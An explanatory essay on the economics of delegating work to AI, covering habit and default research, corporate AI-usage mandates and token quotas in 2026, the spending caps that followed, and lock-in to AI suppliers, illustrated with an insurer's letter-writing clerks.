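Verplanken, Aarts and Van Knippenberg (1997), in *Habit, information acquisition, and the process of making travel mode choices*, found that people with a strong habit of using one mode of travel looked up less information and compared the options less thoroughly than people with a weak habit. When participants had to account for their choices, they looked up more information, but the effect of habit remained. When they had to pay closer attention, the effect of habit disappeared at first but returned in later rounds.

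*Habit and information use in travel mode choices* (1997) reports a similar result for 82 students who judged travel options using details of each trip. Those with stronger habits used the details less, whether or not they had to answer for their judgements.

An insurer that made its clerks give a reason for every letter they had AI write might get more careful choices from all of them, though the clerks with the strongest habits might still look least closely. A reminder on the screen might work only for a while. People may be more careful with letters to real customers than with choices in an experiment, so the effect could be weaker at work.

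Driving records also show people sticking to what they did before. *Do I drive further or move closer?* (Ahonen, Akbar and Warnes, 2024) combines odometer readings with population records for Helsinki, which extended its metro network by more than 60% in 2017. The average trip by public transport took 31 minutes longer than by car in 2015 and 28 minutes longer in 2018. Even so, distances driven and car ownership followed much the same trend as in the rest of Finland.

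Ahonen and colleagues then separated the effects of driver and neighbourhood on distance driven. Lasting differences between drivers explained more than half of the variation, and neighbourhoods explained 0.5%. Several years after moving to Helsinki, people from places with more driving still drove about as much as people in their old area. People who left Helsinki for such places drove more than before. Driving may be easier to take up than to give up, or the places they moved to may have had few buses.

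The figure for drivers reflects more than habit, because people may also keep a job with long trips or a liking for cars. Ahonen and colleagues also found that people drove less and owned fewer cars where public transport became relatively faster, so drivers responded to alternatives. If AI use works the same way, a clerk on the renewals team who gave every letter to AI will probably keep doing so after she transfers to complaints.

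A change of setting can temporarily weaken a habit. In a nationally representative UK survey analysed in *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, people were least likely to commute by car soon after moving home, and the likelihood rose the longer they lived there. Strong environmental attitudes were associated with less car commuting only among recent movers. People who move often may differ from those who stay, although the analysis adjusted for age, income and several other factors.

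AI integration disrupts a clerk's habit of writing letters by hand, much as moving house disrupts daily habits. For a while, her own view of which letters suit AI may influence what she does. A firm that wants clerks to match the tool to the task should ask them to sort the letters during this period, before sending everything to AI becomes routine.

*Understanding how and why travel mode changes*, based on repeated interviews, found that people often switched modes when something disrupted the one they were using, such as a car going in for repair, and only if they had a suitable alternative. Changes to modes they did not use had little influence. Similarly, a clerk who always uses AI to write letters would notice if it went down, but might not notice a new template that let her write them herself in half the time.

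### Two days without the Tube

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike on the London Underground closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom and colleagues used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike. Many had to find another route, but all could return to their old one when the strike ended.

Of these commuters, 6,946 had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Eight days after the strike, on the last day of the data, those whom the strike had pushed off their usual journey were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to be making a different one. Other ways of identifying the affected commuters gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points. Larcom and colleagues think these estimates are too low because those methods count some affected commuters as unaffected.

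After the strike, affected commuters' journeys were about 1% shorter on average, or 20 seconds on a typical 32-minute trip. If the whole saving went to the one in twenty who switched, each saved nearly seven minutes a trip. The strike had lengthened affected commuters' trips by 4.5 minutes each, or 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. At an average saving of 40 seconds a day, they made up that time in 27 working days.

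Larcom and colleagues value saving 40 seconds a day over four years at about £380. If the bother had kept commuters from trying another route, one morning's trial would have had to cost them more than £380. The researchers conclude that people experiment too little. In the abstract of the published version, they say slightly more cautiously that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the result.

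Poor information was part of the reason. Affected commuters were more likely to switch routes if they lived where the Tube map distorts distances most, and there was weaker evidence that users of slower lines were also more likely to switch. For these people the strike corrected a mistaken belief, which is a different problem from habit. Most affected commuters went back to their old route, which was probably the right one for many of them.

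Suppose an outage forced the insurer's clerks to write every letter by hand for two days. Afterwards, they would probably go back to using AI for most letters, though they might keep writing a few kinds themselves. A commuter notices the time she saves, but a clerk rarely learns that her own letter prevented a complaint, so she would learn about speed and effort from the outage but little about errors. The insurer could learn more by having people write a random one in twenty of the letters that AI normally writes, then comparing complaint rates for the human and AI letters.

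### People who use AI for everything

The closest evidence on AI habits comes from young adults. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the US aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. The survey ran from June to August 2025, and 74 respondents agreed that they were dependent on AI.

Participants linked dependence to frequent use, saving time, and handing over thinking, such as learning and decision-making, to AI. The researchers divide frequent use into *habitual use*, in which people turn to AI first, and *acontextual use*, in which they use it in many settings whether or not it is appropriate. One participant said AI was "the first thing" that came to mind when a question arose. Others described friends who put every question to AI instead of searching for sources.

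The group who felt dependent on AI typically used it several times a day, while the rest used it several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the groups. This fits habit better than absorption, since a habit consists of many short, automatic starts.

Milton and colleagues recruited participants through a survey platform and an interns' newsletter, and the sample does not represent all young adults. The study relies on self-reports, and some of its examples are participants' descriptions of someone else. Participants who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales of AI dependence, so the scales measure something different from what these participants mean by the word.

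The study did not measure whether AI suited the tasks. One participant reported using AI for a lot of things, such as making plans and checking facts, and AI may do some of these well. The answers show that some people feel they no longer choose between tools, but not how often they use the wrong one. The answers also concern general-purpose chatbots, so this feeling can arise without a firm integrating AI.

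### When AI is the first button

A *default* is the option that applies if a person does nothing. It doesn't depend on repetition, so it can affect even a clerk's first reply to a customer. If the system drafts a reply whenever she opens a customer's message, AI drafting is the default, and writing the reply herself takes an extra decision.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, and by 27 percentage points in the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice. If the same increase applied to letters, clerks who used AI for 40 letters in 100 when they had to open it would use it for 67 when it opened automatically.

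Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Defaults worked better when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and clerks are likely to see management's AI button as both. The paper also cites a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them, so clerks who think the button is there to cut jobs may avoid it.

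The ease of opting out made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it by much. In most, opting out took little more than ticking a box. A clerk who has to find an old template and type out the customer's details faces a much larger obstacle.

Time pressure may matter more. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) combines four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, with four pilots. It reports that defaults had a larger effect when people had little time to decide, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. A clerk with forty letters to finish by five o'clock is therefore more likely to accept the AI draft on her screen than a colleague with ten. A firm that raises her daily quota because AI is fast may also strengthen the default.

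The average effect may be much smaller than 27 points. Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which inflates the published average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, but they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary so much.

Later work looked at *nudges* in general, meaning changes to how people see their options, including defaults. Mertens and co-authors combined 447 estimates and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) adjusted that average by combining several models of publication bias, and the effect fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Using only the most precise estimate from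 each study gave 0.23 for that group. The group also includes other ways of arranging options, so its figures don't measure the effect of defaults alone.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) objects that an average near zero hides large differences between nudges. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, the 91% share of positive observed effects implies that many negative results went unpublished. An alternative explanation is that most nudges do a little and a few do a lot. By the critique's calculation, nudges with a positive effect average 0.26 even in the corrected model.

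That last figure is less reassuring than it seems, because effects that varied as much as the model estimates but averaged zero would still give about 0.24 if someone counted only the positive ones. The objection does show that a particular default can matter even if nudges do little on average. In one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement plan when the employer enrolled them automatically. An insurer would have to test its own button to learn its effect, for example by having drafts appear automatically for half its teams.

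### Making people prove that AI can't do it

Some companies have made this default a written rule. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo he had sent to staff. He wrote that teams "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" before asking for more people or resources, and that "reflexive" AI use was a basic expectation of everyone at the company. Later that month Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, told staff that a team would get new positions only if it could not automate more of its work. Other firms have gone further and set targets for how many tokens their staff use.

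Such a rule shifts the burden of proof to the person who wants a human to do the work. This can move as many tasks to AI as a change in costs would, but with a different result for the firm. For the insurer in the opening example, AI saves £8.40 on producing each letter but makes two more errors per hundred, so people should write the letters on which an error would cost more than £420. If a clerk has to spend £10 worth of her time justifying each letter she keeps, she will do so only when an error would cost more than £920, even if she cares only about the insurer's costs.

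If clerks' time instead cost £10 more per letter, the threshold would also rise to £920, but AI would then actually be cheaper up to that point. The rule raises the threshold without increasing AI's advantage over clerks. On a letter where an error costs £900, using AI costs the insurer £9.60 more than using the clerk. The insurer pays the extra because the clerk did not think it worth arguing.

Allowing one justification to cover a whole category would remove most of this loss. If the clerk justifies 1,000 similar letters at once, the £10 comes to a penny a letter. Shopify's rule works somewhat like this, because a team justifies a new position rather than every task.

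The standard of proof then matters more than the time it takes. Under Lütke's wording, teams must show that AI can't do the work, not that a person would do it better. In 97 cases out of 100, AI gets the letter to the customer who is threatening to sue right. A team could not honestly show that AI can't write it, even though giving the letter to a clerk saves the insurer £31.60. A rule could keep the burden of proof on teams but require them to show that a person would do the work better at an acceptable cost, including the cost of errors.

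The best argument for these rules is that people experiment too little. A team that must try AI before it hires may find something useful, as some London commuters did when a two-day strike made them try other routes. Lütke's memo also encouraged experiments by asking teams to imagine their area with AI agents already on the team. But once the strike ended, commuters could compare both routes and choose the one they preferred, whereas a standing rule pushes a team towards AI even after it has tried AI and found it worse.

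A rule about new staff doesn't affect existing work at first, but its effect grows with the workload. If the number of letters rises by 10% a year and the team can't hire, AI will write 38% of them after five years, even if the clerks write as many as before.

The effects of these rules are hard to judge. Shopify's staff had already fallen from about 8,300 to about 8,100 during 2024, before the memo, so a further fall would not show that the rule worked. Von Ahn said in May 2025 that Duolingo was still hiring as fast as before. Neither fact shows whether the companies gave AI work that people would have done better.

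Comparisons between companies can't settle the question either. *AI-Native Firms* studied US venture-backed startups and companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. Those built around AI were 25% smaller than other startups of the same age and industry, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were about 15% lower. Investors valued them about the same. But these companies chose to build around AI, and their products and founders may differ too.

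### Founders who build AI into the work

Colaiacovo and Koning asked 199 founders of North American technology startups, which averaged 16 employees, how they decide what to delegate to AI. Their Harvard Business School working paper, *Delegating to AI* (2026), which Antoine Buteau summarises, separates firms that deliberately built AI into their workflows from those where staff use it when convenient.

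The founders estimated how many more employees they would need to produce the same output at the same quality without generative AI.

| Founders | Extra employees needed without AI, on average | Extra hours needed without AI, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Formally integrated AI | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Informal use | 24% | 33% |

At these averages, a 16-person firm that had formally integrated AI would need about 31 people without it, and one that had not would need about 20. Founders who had formally integrated AI were also more likely to say that it helped them avoid or postpone hiring.

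This is only an association. Founders who expect AI to save a lot of work have more reason to integrate it, and those who have integrated it may not want to admit that it saved little. The figures are guesses about a hypothetical company, and a few very large guesses raise the averages. Across all the AI-using founders, the average was 55%, but the median was 17%, and about 30% said they would need nobody extra.

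In the paper's customer service experiment, founders rated how likely they were to give the work to a person alone (42% on average), to AI alone (39%), or to a person working with AI (74%). Few founders seem to treat AI working alone as the default, even in companies that mostly sell AI products.

Founders who rated AI's ability more highly were more willing to delegate, but willingness still varied widely among founders who gave similar ratings. The researchers randomly assigned founders to see either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. Those who saw the optimistic information rated AI's ability about 5 points higher and were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone.

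The founders reacted to the information, so they were not delegating purely out of habit. But they were answering a survey about a single decision and had time to think. Habits and defaults have the most influence when people make the same decision repeatedly, as a clerk might forty times a day.

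## Usage targets, and what happened when the bills arrived

Shopify's memo set conditions for hiring. In early 2026 many firms also began to track how much AI each employee used, and some rewarded the heaviest users. People called the practice of using as many tokens as possible *tokenmaxxing*. By the summer, several of the same firms were limiting AI use because of its cost.

### Counting tokens

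In February, the consulting company Accenture began requiring senior staff to use AI or risk losing out on promotion, according to *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026). *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova et al., 2026) describes similar pressure at Meta and Salesforce. A Meta employee made a dashboard that ranked colleagues by token use, and they competed for first place until it was taken down after press reports. Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets. Amazon scored staff on their use of Kiro, its AI platform, according to *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026), in the trade publication Human Resources Director. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 of tokens, according to *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (ABC News, 2026).

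Chinese firms did the same. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* ("AI use enters performance reviews", 2026) describes a Shenzhen internet company that requires programmers to have AI generate more than 80% of their code. Those who fall short get a worse quarterly review. The head of Xiaomi's AI models said team members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign.

A manager who has bought an AI system needs evidence that it is working, and usage data arrives first. The supplier's records give a weekly token count for each employee. Return on investment may take a year to appear, and AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of other factors, such as new customers or a better sales team. Agarwal and colleagues note that suppliers don't share the content of sessions by default and few companies record it, so the buyer usually sees only the token count.

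Sunk costs could affect delegation through these targets, even if the clerks don't know what the firm paid. An idle system makes the purchase look like a waste, and a usage target makes the system look busy. But firms also have forward-looking reasons to set targets. Staff may need a push to learn an unfamiliar tool, and according to Huxiu, technology companies want their own AI tools to be widely used inside the firm before they sell them to others.

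Even use is hard to summarise in one number. In April the veteran programmer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow. Google replied that it had 40,000 weekly users of AI agents, and Yegge responded with a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both could be right, because a minority of people use most of the tokens. Among the engineers they studied, the heaviest third used 79%.

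### How a quota changes the choice

A quota gives a clerk a reason to use AI regardless of how well it does the task. At the firm with 100,000 letters, a clerk answers 800 a month, 80 of them delicate. The firm saves $5.50 when AI writes a routine letter and loses $14.50 when it writes a delicate one, so she should give AI only the 720 routine letters. If the firm requires her to use AI for 95% of her letters, she has to give it 760, including 40 delicate ones, which cost the firm $580 a month.

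She could also meet the quota by asking for 40 drafts and throwing them away. At $1 of tokens each, the firm would lose $40 and a little of her time, which is less than it would lose if she complied honestly. Huxiu describes staff who similarly pass off proposals they wrote themselves as AI's work because managers would not approve them otherwise.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how employees at a large Chinese medical-device company responded to a minimum quota for AI use. In March 2025 the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff, but only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the quota got a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. By the end of June,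 59.1% had used the assistant at least once.

An employee who has been warned before and has submitted 199 queries by the last day of the month can avoid the fine by submitting one more, but she gains nothing from any after that. In the last days of the month, many people submitted queries at more than twice the earlier rate. Staff behavior changed after the head office halved the target in July.

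| Staff who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than a tenth over it | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated, personal or off-task | 31% | 18% |

The head office announced the lower target in an informal memo. Some branches adopted it at once and others waited for confirmation, so 19 of the 42 branches switched in July and 15 still enforced the old target in December. This let Gong and colleagues compare branches under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per person a month, or 30%, and 26 of those were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than 3, which could be chance, but a fall of about 12 is also within the margin of error.

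Monthly sales rose 7% under the lower target among the 500 or so sales staff whose results the researchers could see. One likely reason is that staff had been using selling time to make up queries, though the data don't rule out other explanations. The sales figures come from only eight branches, but leaving out any one of them made little difference.

In the study, a query counts as useful if it is related to work and the employee has not already asked it that month. This doesn't measure whether AI suited the task, so a salesperson's question about a hospital's past orders counts even if looking them up herself would have been more reliable.

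The higher target did get people to try the assistant, and some of them may have found good uses for it. CUHK Business School describes an experiment in which a Chinese online education company temporarily required its sales staff to use an AI tool that suggested teachers for trial classes. The company had designed the tool to raise sales, but staff had underused it, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. Although the researchers only wanted a fair test, staff kept using the tool after the requirement ended. Some London commuters likewise kept their new route after the Tube strike.

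Mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and then look for ways to comply superficially, according to research co-authored by Arvind Karunakaran, a management scholar at Stanford University. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article from November about the research. Karunakaran recommends encouraging staff to experiment and share what works. Together, the studies suggest that firms should require people to try AI for a few weeks, then drop the requirement and see which uses people keep.

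### What more tokens buy

Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, for five weeks in the summer of 2026. JetBrains had set no spending target. The researchers compared each engineer's token use with their *commits* (saved code changes). Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers used at least 39 times as many tokens in a heavy week as in a light one.

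This makes Huang's advice look expensive. Suppose an engineer's output is worth her $500,000 salary, and a target doubles her yearly token spending from $125,000 to $250,000. If the JetBrains association is causal, her output rises by about 10%, so the firm gains $50,000 but spends another $125,000. Even with a 25% rise, the top of the researchers' range, the firm only breaks even. But doubling her spending from $5,000 to $10,000 would bring the same $50,000 gain for only $5,000 more. A target may therefore pay off for people who barely use AI and lose money on those who already use it heavily.

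Commits leave out much of what engineers do with AI. In a separate JetBrains survey, technical staff had used coding agents for research, planning or other work besides coding in 89% of evaluations. Some of that work is valuable and some is waste, and a token count doesn't show which is which.

Output targets can be costly too. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of a company that told its engineers to double the number of finished code changes. They did, but the company's AI spending rose at least 20-fold.

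### The best model for every email

Staff can also meet a quota with either a cheap model or an expensive one, and those who don't see the bill have little reason to consider the price. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, says in the ABC News article that many companies and users default to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, for everything, "including generating emails".

Suppose a strong model costs $1 a task and a weaker one 10 cents, and the weaker one makes one more mistake per hundred tasks. For an internal email, where a mistake costs $5, the extra mistakes cost an average of 5 cents a task, so the weaker model is 85 cents cheaper. For a summary of a lawsuit, where a mistake costs $2,000, the extra mistakes cost an average of $20 a task, so the strong model is $19.10 cheaper. A clerk who pays for neither model chooses the strong one both times, because it makes fewer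 mistakes.

She would also have to know which model is good enough for each task, and people are slow to learn where AI is weak. If she always chooses the best model, she doesn't have to work that out. If the firm ranks staff by tokens or spending, choosing a cheaper model may count against her.

### The bills arrive

*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp, in which the median business spent four times as much on AI in February 2026 as a year before. This spending is hard to forecast, and often no single department is responsible for it. Wang said that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. A company that spends $200 a month on each of its 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. If that doubled every two months, it would reach $256 million a month after a year.

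Agents were a large part of the reason. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and each call resends most of the earlier conversation. At JetBrains, the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that agents tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token collapsed.

Uber was among the first to react. It had told employees to use AI as much as possible, and its chief technology officer said the company had used up its whole AI budget in four months. In May its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and finished features "is not there yet". In early June the company capped employees' use of tools such as Claude Code.

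By mid-June, AT&T had begun limiting some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, according to Constantin, who cites The Information. GitHub had recently moved from a flat subscription to charging by the token. Constantin also reports that Walmart was capping use and that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard.

Meta reversed course in stages. It warned employees that token budgets and controls were coming, because its internal AI use could cost billions of dollars in 2026. In September it told engineers that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact.

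In July, Atlassian, an Australian software company, gave its research and development staff "AI wallets" of $500 to $2,000 a month, depending on their role. Their use stops when the money runs out, but they can ask for more. A spokesperson said the wallets raised the amount staff could spend, so they may not have been a cut. At the end of the month, the Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported that rising costs were changing employers' incentives for AI use more widely. Microsoft introduced limits on token use in early August, according to Moore's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (2026).

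On 1 October, Accenture began limiting its central funding for Claude to $29 per person each month, according to an internal announcement quoted in Cox (2026), *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*. The limit is less strict than the headline suggests, because employees can spend more if a project or team agrees to pay, and a premium plan includes $250 of tokens a week. In the reply Cox quotes, an Accenture spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the $29 figure, but said the company makes AI available to all its people and aims "to provide the right tool for the right work".

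In late October, Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company wants them to embrace AI but also to recognise when it doesn't help. Amazon called token use a "deeply flawed" measure of how teams use AI, though it has not stopped measuring, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Amazon objected to treating such measures as performance targets, which can raise costs and add complexity.

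### What the caps say about sunk costs

These reversals are a rough test of whether sunk investment drives delegation. Uber had spent the money to introduce its AI tools before June, and the cap recovered none of it. If managers had mainly wanted to avoid wasting that money, they should have resisted limits on the tools, but they imposed limits within months, when further use became too expensive.

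The Chinese medical-device company is a cleaner test, because every branch used the same assistant and the company had already paid for it. In the first month, before the company set a usage target, 85% of staff never opened the assistant. Use rose after the company set a target and fell by 30% in the branches that halved the target. The payment didn't change, so it can't explain the rise or the fall.

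The payment may still explain why there was a target, since a company that had not built an assistant would have had no reason to require 200 queries a month. But the company that set the target halved it after three months because staff found it too demanding, and Amazon scrapped its leaderboard. Managers who felt bound by past spending would probably have kept the original target and the leaderboard longer.

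The evidence from the American companies is weaker. Prices, budgets and managers' messages changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Few firms have published how much their staff used AI, or how good the work was, before and after a cap. A cap that cuts staff off when the money runs out will lower their use whatever their motives, so a fall in use would not show that they were responding to the price.

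Token spending can also fall without any drop in delegation. A clerk who switches to a model that costs a tenth as much can still give AI every letter, so AI remains the default for her work. A firm would have to count tasks to see whether any went back to people.

The reactions at Accenture suggest that who pays matters a great deal. One employee who used more than $500 a month asked how to move to a premium plan quickly, because the extra charges had "a significant impact on project costs". Others also looked for ways to keep spending as much as before, apparently with a different budget paying for it. This fits the idea that people had used AI more because it was free to them, and it also suggests that some found the tool valuable enough to argue for.

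On this evidence, price and policy explain the large swings in AI use during 2026 better than sunk costs do. But a sunk-cost effect of a few per cent, the size Ho and colleagues found among Singapore's drivers, could go unnoticed among changes this large.

### Caps, cheaper models and internal bills

A cap reduces token use, but whether it improves delegation depends on which tasks people go back to doing themselves. Suppose the clerk with 800 letters a month has been giving them all to AI, at $1 of tokens per letter, and the firm introduces a cap. The table compares the firm's costs with those before the cap.

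| Monthly cap | What the clerk does | Letters she writes herself | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Uses AI until the money runs out | 270 routine, 30 delicate | Loses $1,050 |
| $500 | Takes back the delicate letters first | 220 routine, 80 delicate | Loses $50 |
| $720 | Takes back the delicate letters first | 80 delicate | Gains $1,160 |

The smaller cap saves $300 in tokens, but it forces her to write hundreds of routine letters that AI would have written more cheaply. The larger cap helps because it happens to match the number of letters that suit AI, and she sorts those from the rest. A firm would hardly need a cap if it knew the right number for each clerk.

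Caps mainly affect the heaviest users, who may be the wrong people to restrict. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at most 36% of the heaviest users' token spending was unrelated to how many commits they made that week, compared with just over half for everyone else. Heavy users still accounted for most of the unrelated spending because they used so many more tokens. A cap reduces both kinds of spending, which can't be told apart by token count.

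Atlassian's wallet softens this by letting people ask for more. Its staff have to justify using more AI, whereas Shopify's rule makes staff justify using a person. If asking takes a while, some will give up on AI for tasks that suit it.

*Model routing* tries to cut the cost of each task instead. Software judges how difficult a request is and sends easy ones to a cheaper model. Suppose a clerk has 90 internal emails and 10 lawsuit summaries and has been using the $1 model for all of them. A router that sent only the emails to the 10-cent model would save the firm $76.50. If it also sent four of the summaries to that model, the extra mistakes would cancel the saving. So the router, like the clerk, has to recognise the tasks on which a mistake would be expensive.

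Agarwal and colleagues advise companies to try routing and sending the model less context before they cap engineers' usage. They did not test this advice, but one of their findings makes it plausible. A new model became available at JetBrains in the fourth week of the study and accounted for 45% of token spending within two weeks. In weeks when engineers used that model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. They had evidently moved much of their work to the newest model, whether or not the work needed it.

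Companies also have to check that saving tokens saves money. In a study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, removing 38.4% of the text that a coding agent's tools returned to it raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

When a firm charges departments for what they use, as Accenture does above $29, project leaders see roughly what one more task costs and can decide whether it is worth it. Charging by consumption also keeps the sunk cost of integration out of the price of each task. A project leader may still delegate too much if another department has to deal with the errors. If the letters team pays $1 in tokens and the complaints team handles the customers upset by a bad letter, the letters team still has a reason to send AI the delicate letters. The firm would have to charge the letters team for the complaints as well.

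## The cost of changing supplier and the cost of going back to people

A project leader who finds that AI costs too much can look for a cheaper supplier or give the work back to people. Either move can be expensive, but for different reasons. *Technological Perspective on Digital Sovereignty* (2024) notes that people who discuss lock-in often fail to distinguish dependence on an IT system from dependence on the company that makes it. A firm that uses AI can have one kind of dependence without the other. An insurer might be able to move its letters from Claude to Google's Gemini within a month, yet have no clerks left who could write them.

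### Leaving a supplier

A *switching cost* is the cost of moving from one supplier or way of working to another. Suppose the firm with 100,000 letters a year would have to spend $50,000 to move to a new AI supplier, mostly on testing the new model and reviewing its security. If the firm wants to recover that money within a year, its current supplier can charge up to 50 cents a letter more than an equally good rival and keep the customer.

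Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that suppliers foresee this power over their customers and compete for it in advance with introductory offers. These offers may offset the high prices a firm pays later. Lock-in still does harm when it stops customers from moving to a supplier that has become more efficient. With AI, the best supplier for a given kind of work can change several times a year.

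How hard it is to change AI supplier in 2026 depends on how a firm integrated AI. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) compares firms that write their own software with firms that buy it. A firm that calls an AI model from its own program can switch fairly cheaply, because it keeps its code and several suppliers offer comparable models. Packaged software is harder to leave, and vendors are adding AI assistants that a customer would lose by leaving. An insurer with its own letter-writing program can point the program at a different model. If it uses the assistant built into its claims software, it can use only the models the vendor offers, and may have to replace the claims software to get others.

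Changing supplier is the easier case, but it still takes work. Instructions that suit one model can produce worse letters from another, so the insurer has to run its tests again, and it still owes any minimum spending it promised the old supplier. Data connections carry over better than they used to, because OpenAI and Google have adopted the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's common format for linking models to data and tools. Individual users can switch models very quickly if their software offers a choice, as the engineers at JetBrains did when a new model came out.

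The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is meant to make it cheaper to leave cloud services. Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer only what the move costs the provider, and after that date it may not charge for the move at all. Providers can't require more than two months' notice, and they then normally have 30 days to complete the move. Most AI services that firms use over the internet probably fall under these rules. But the Act still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and it doesn't reduce the customer's own costs, which make up nearly all of the $50,000 in the letters example.

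### How much loyalty is lock-in?

Most measurements of lock-in come from older kinds of computing. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, studied more than 550 mainframe purchases by US federal offices from 1972 to 1983. He analyzed the choice of computer maker with the same logit model that economists use for the choice between cars and trains.

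A federal office that already had a maker's computer system was more likely to choose that maker again, but how much it had invested with the maker mostly made no difference. This counts against the sunk-cost effect, which predicts that offices that had spent more would be more loyal. Greenstein suggests that switching costs may consist mainly of one-off work, such as setting up an operating system and training staff, which an office faces however much equipment it owns. However, Congress was also pressing agencies to buy competitively, which may have weakened the effect of past spending.

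Compatibility also affected whether offices stayed with IBM. Offices with machines from IBM's 360 and 370 series could move to compatible newer models, and they chose IBM again about as often as other makers' customers stayed with their own supplier. Offices with only older IBM machines, which had few compatible successors, chose almost as if they had never owned an IBM system. They had to pay for conversion whichever maker they chose. Customers of an AI supplier that retires a model are in a similar position, since they have to test a replacement anyway and testing a rival's model at the same time costs little more.

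Greenstein warns that a repeat purchase may mean only that the customer was satisfied. Hong and Rezende (2011), in *Lock-In and Unobserved Preferences in Server Operating Systems*, tried to separate lock-in from preference using several years of data on firms that ran Windows or Linux on their servers. The usual methods showed that a firm's choice depended strongly on its previous one. When Hong and Rezende allowed for differences in firms' preferences, by assuming that firms with the same history of choices had similar preferences, the estimated lock-in became considerably smaller. Some lock-in may remain, and their sample does not represent all US firms, but many firms seem to have kept Windows because they preferred it.

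Surveys about *enterprise resource planning* (ERP) systems, which run a company's accounts, orders and stock, have the same difficulty. Chang (2020), in *What drives organizations to switch to cloud ERP systems?*, surveyed 212 top managers and owners in Taiwan. Those who saw higher switching costs were less inclined to move to a cloud system. Satisfaction with the old system was one predictor of higher perceived switching costs, so these costs may partly reflect how well the old system worked.

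Furneaux and Wade's *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement* (2017) surveyed 112 senior IT managers. Those whose firms had invested more in a system tended to see replacing it as riskier, and those who saw more risk tended to have weaker intentions to replace it. Managers may be right about the risk, since a system that took years to set up is often hard to replace, but they may also be using it to justify the money already spent. Both surveys asked about intentions, and neither shows what the firms went on to do.

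Contracts can also raise switching costs. In September 2025 the European Commission began investigating SAP, the largest maker of ERP software, over support for systems that customers run on their own computers. Reuters reported that regulators suspected SAP of making it difficult to switch vendors. In July 2026 SAP made binding commitments, described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns*. Customers may now use different support providers for different parts of their systems and may end their licences in certain cases. SAP (2026) has also dropped its fee for returning to its support service, worldwide and for ten years. A fee for returning discourages customers from leaving, and firms considering switching off AI face a similar deterrent.

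### Keyboards and small beginnings

Economists use *path dependence* for cases in which early, perhaps accidental choices determine the outcome. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example when he argued that typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, offices bought it because typists knew it, and the better Dvorak layout never caught on. In 1989 Brian Arthur showed mathematically that if a technology becomes more attractive with each new user, a few chance decisions at the start can settle which of two technologies everyone ends up using.

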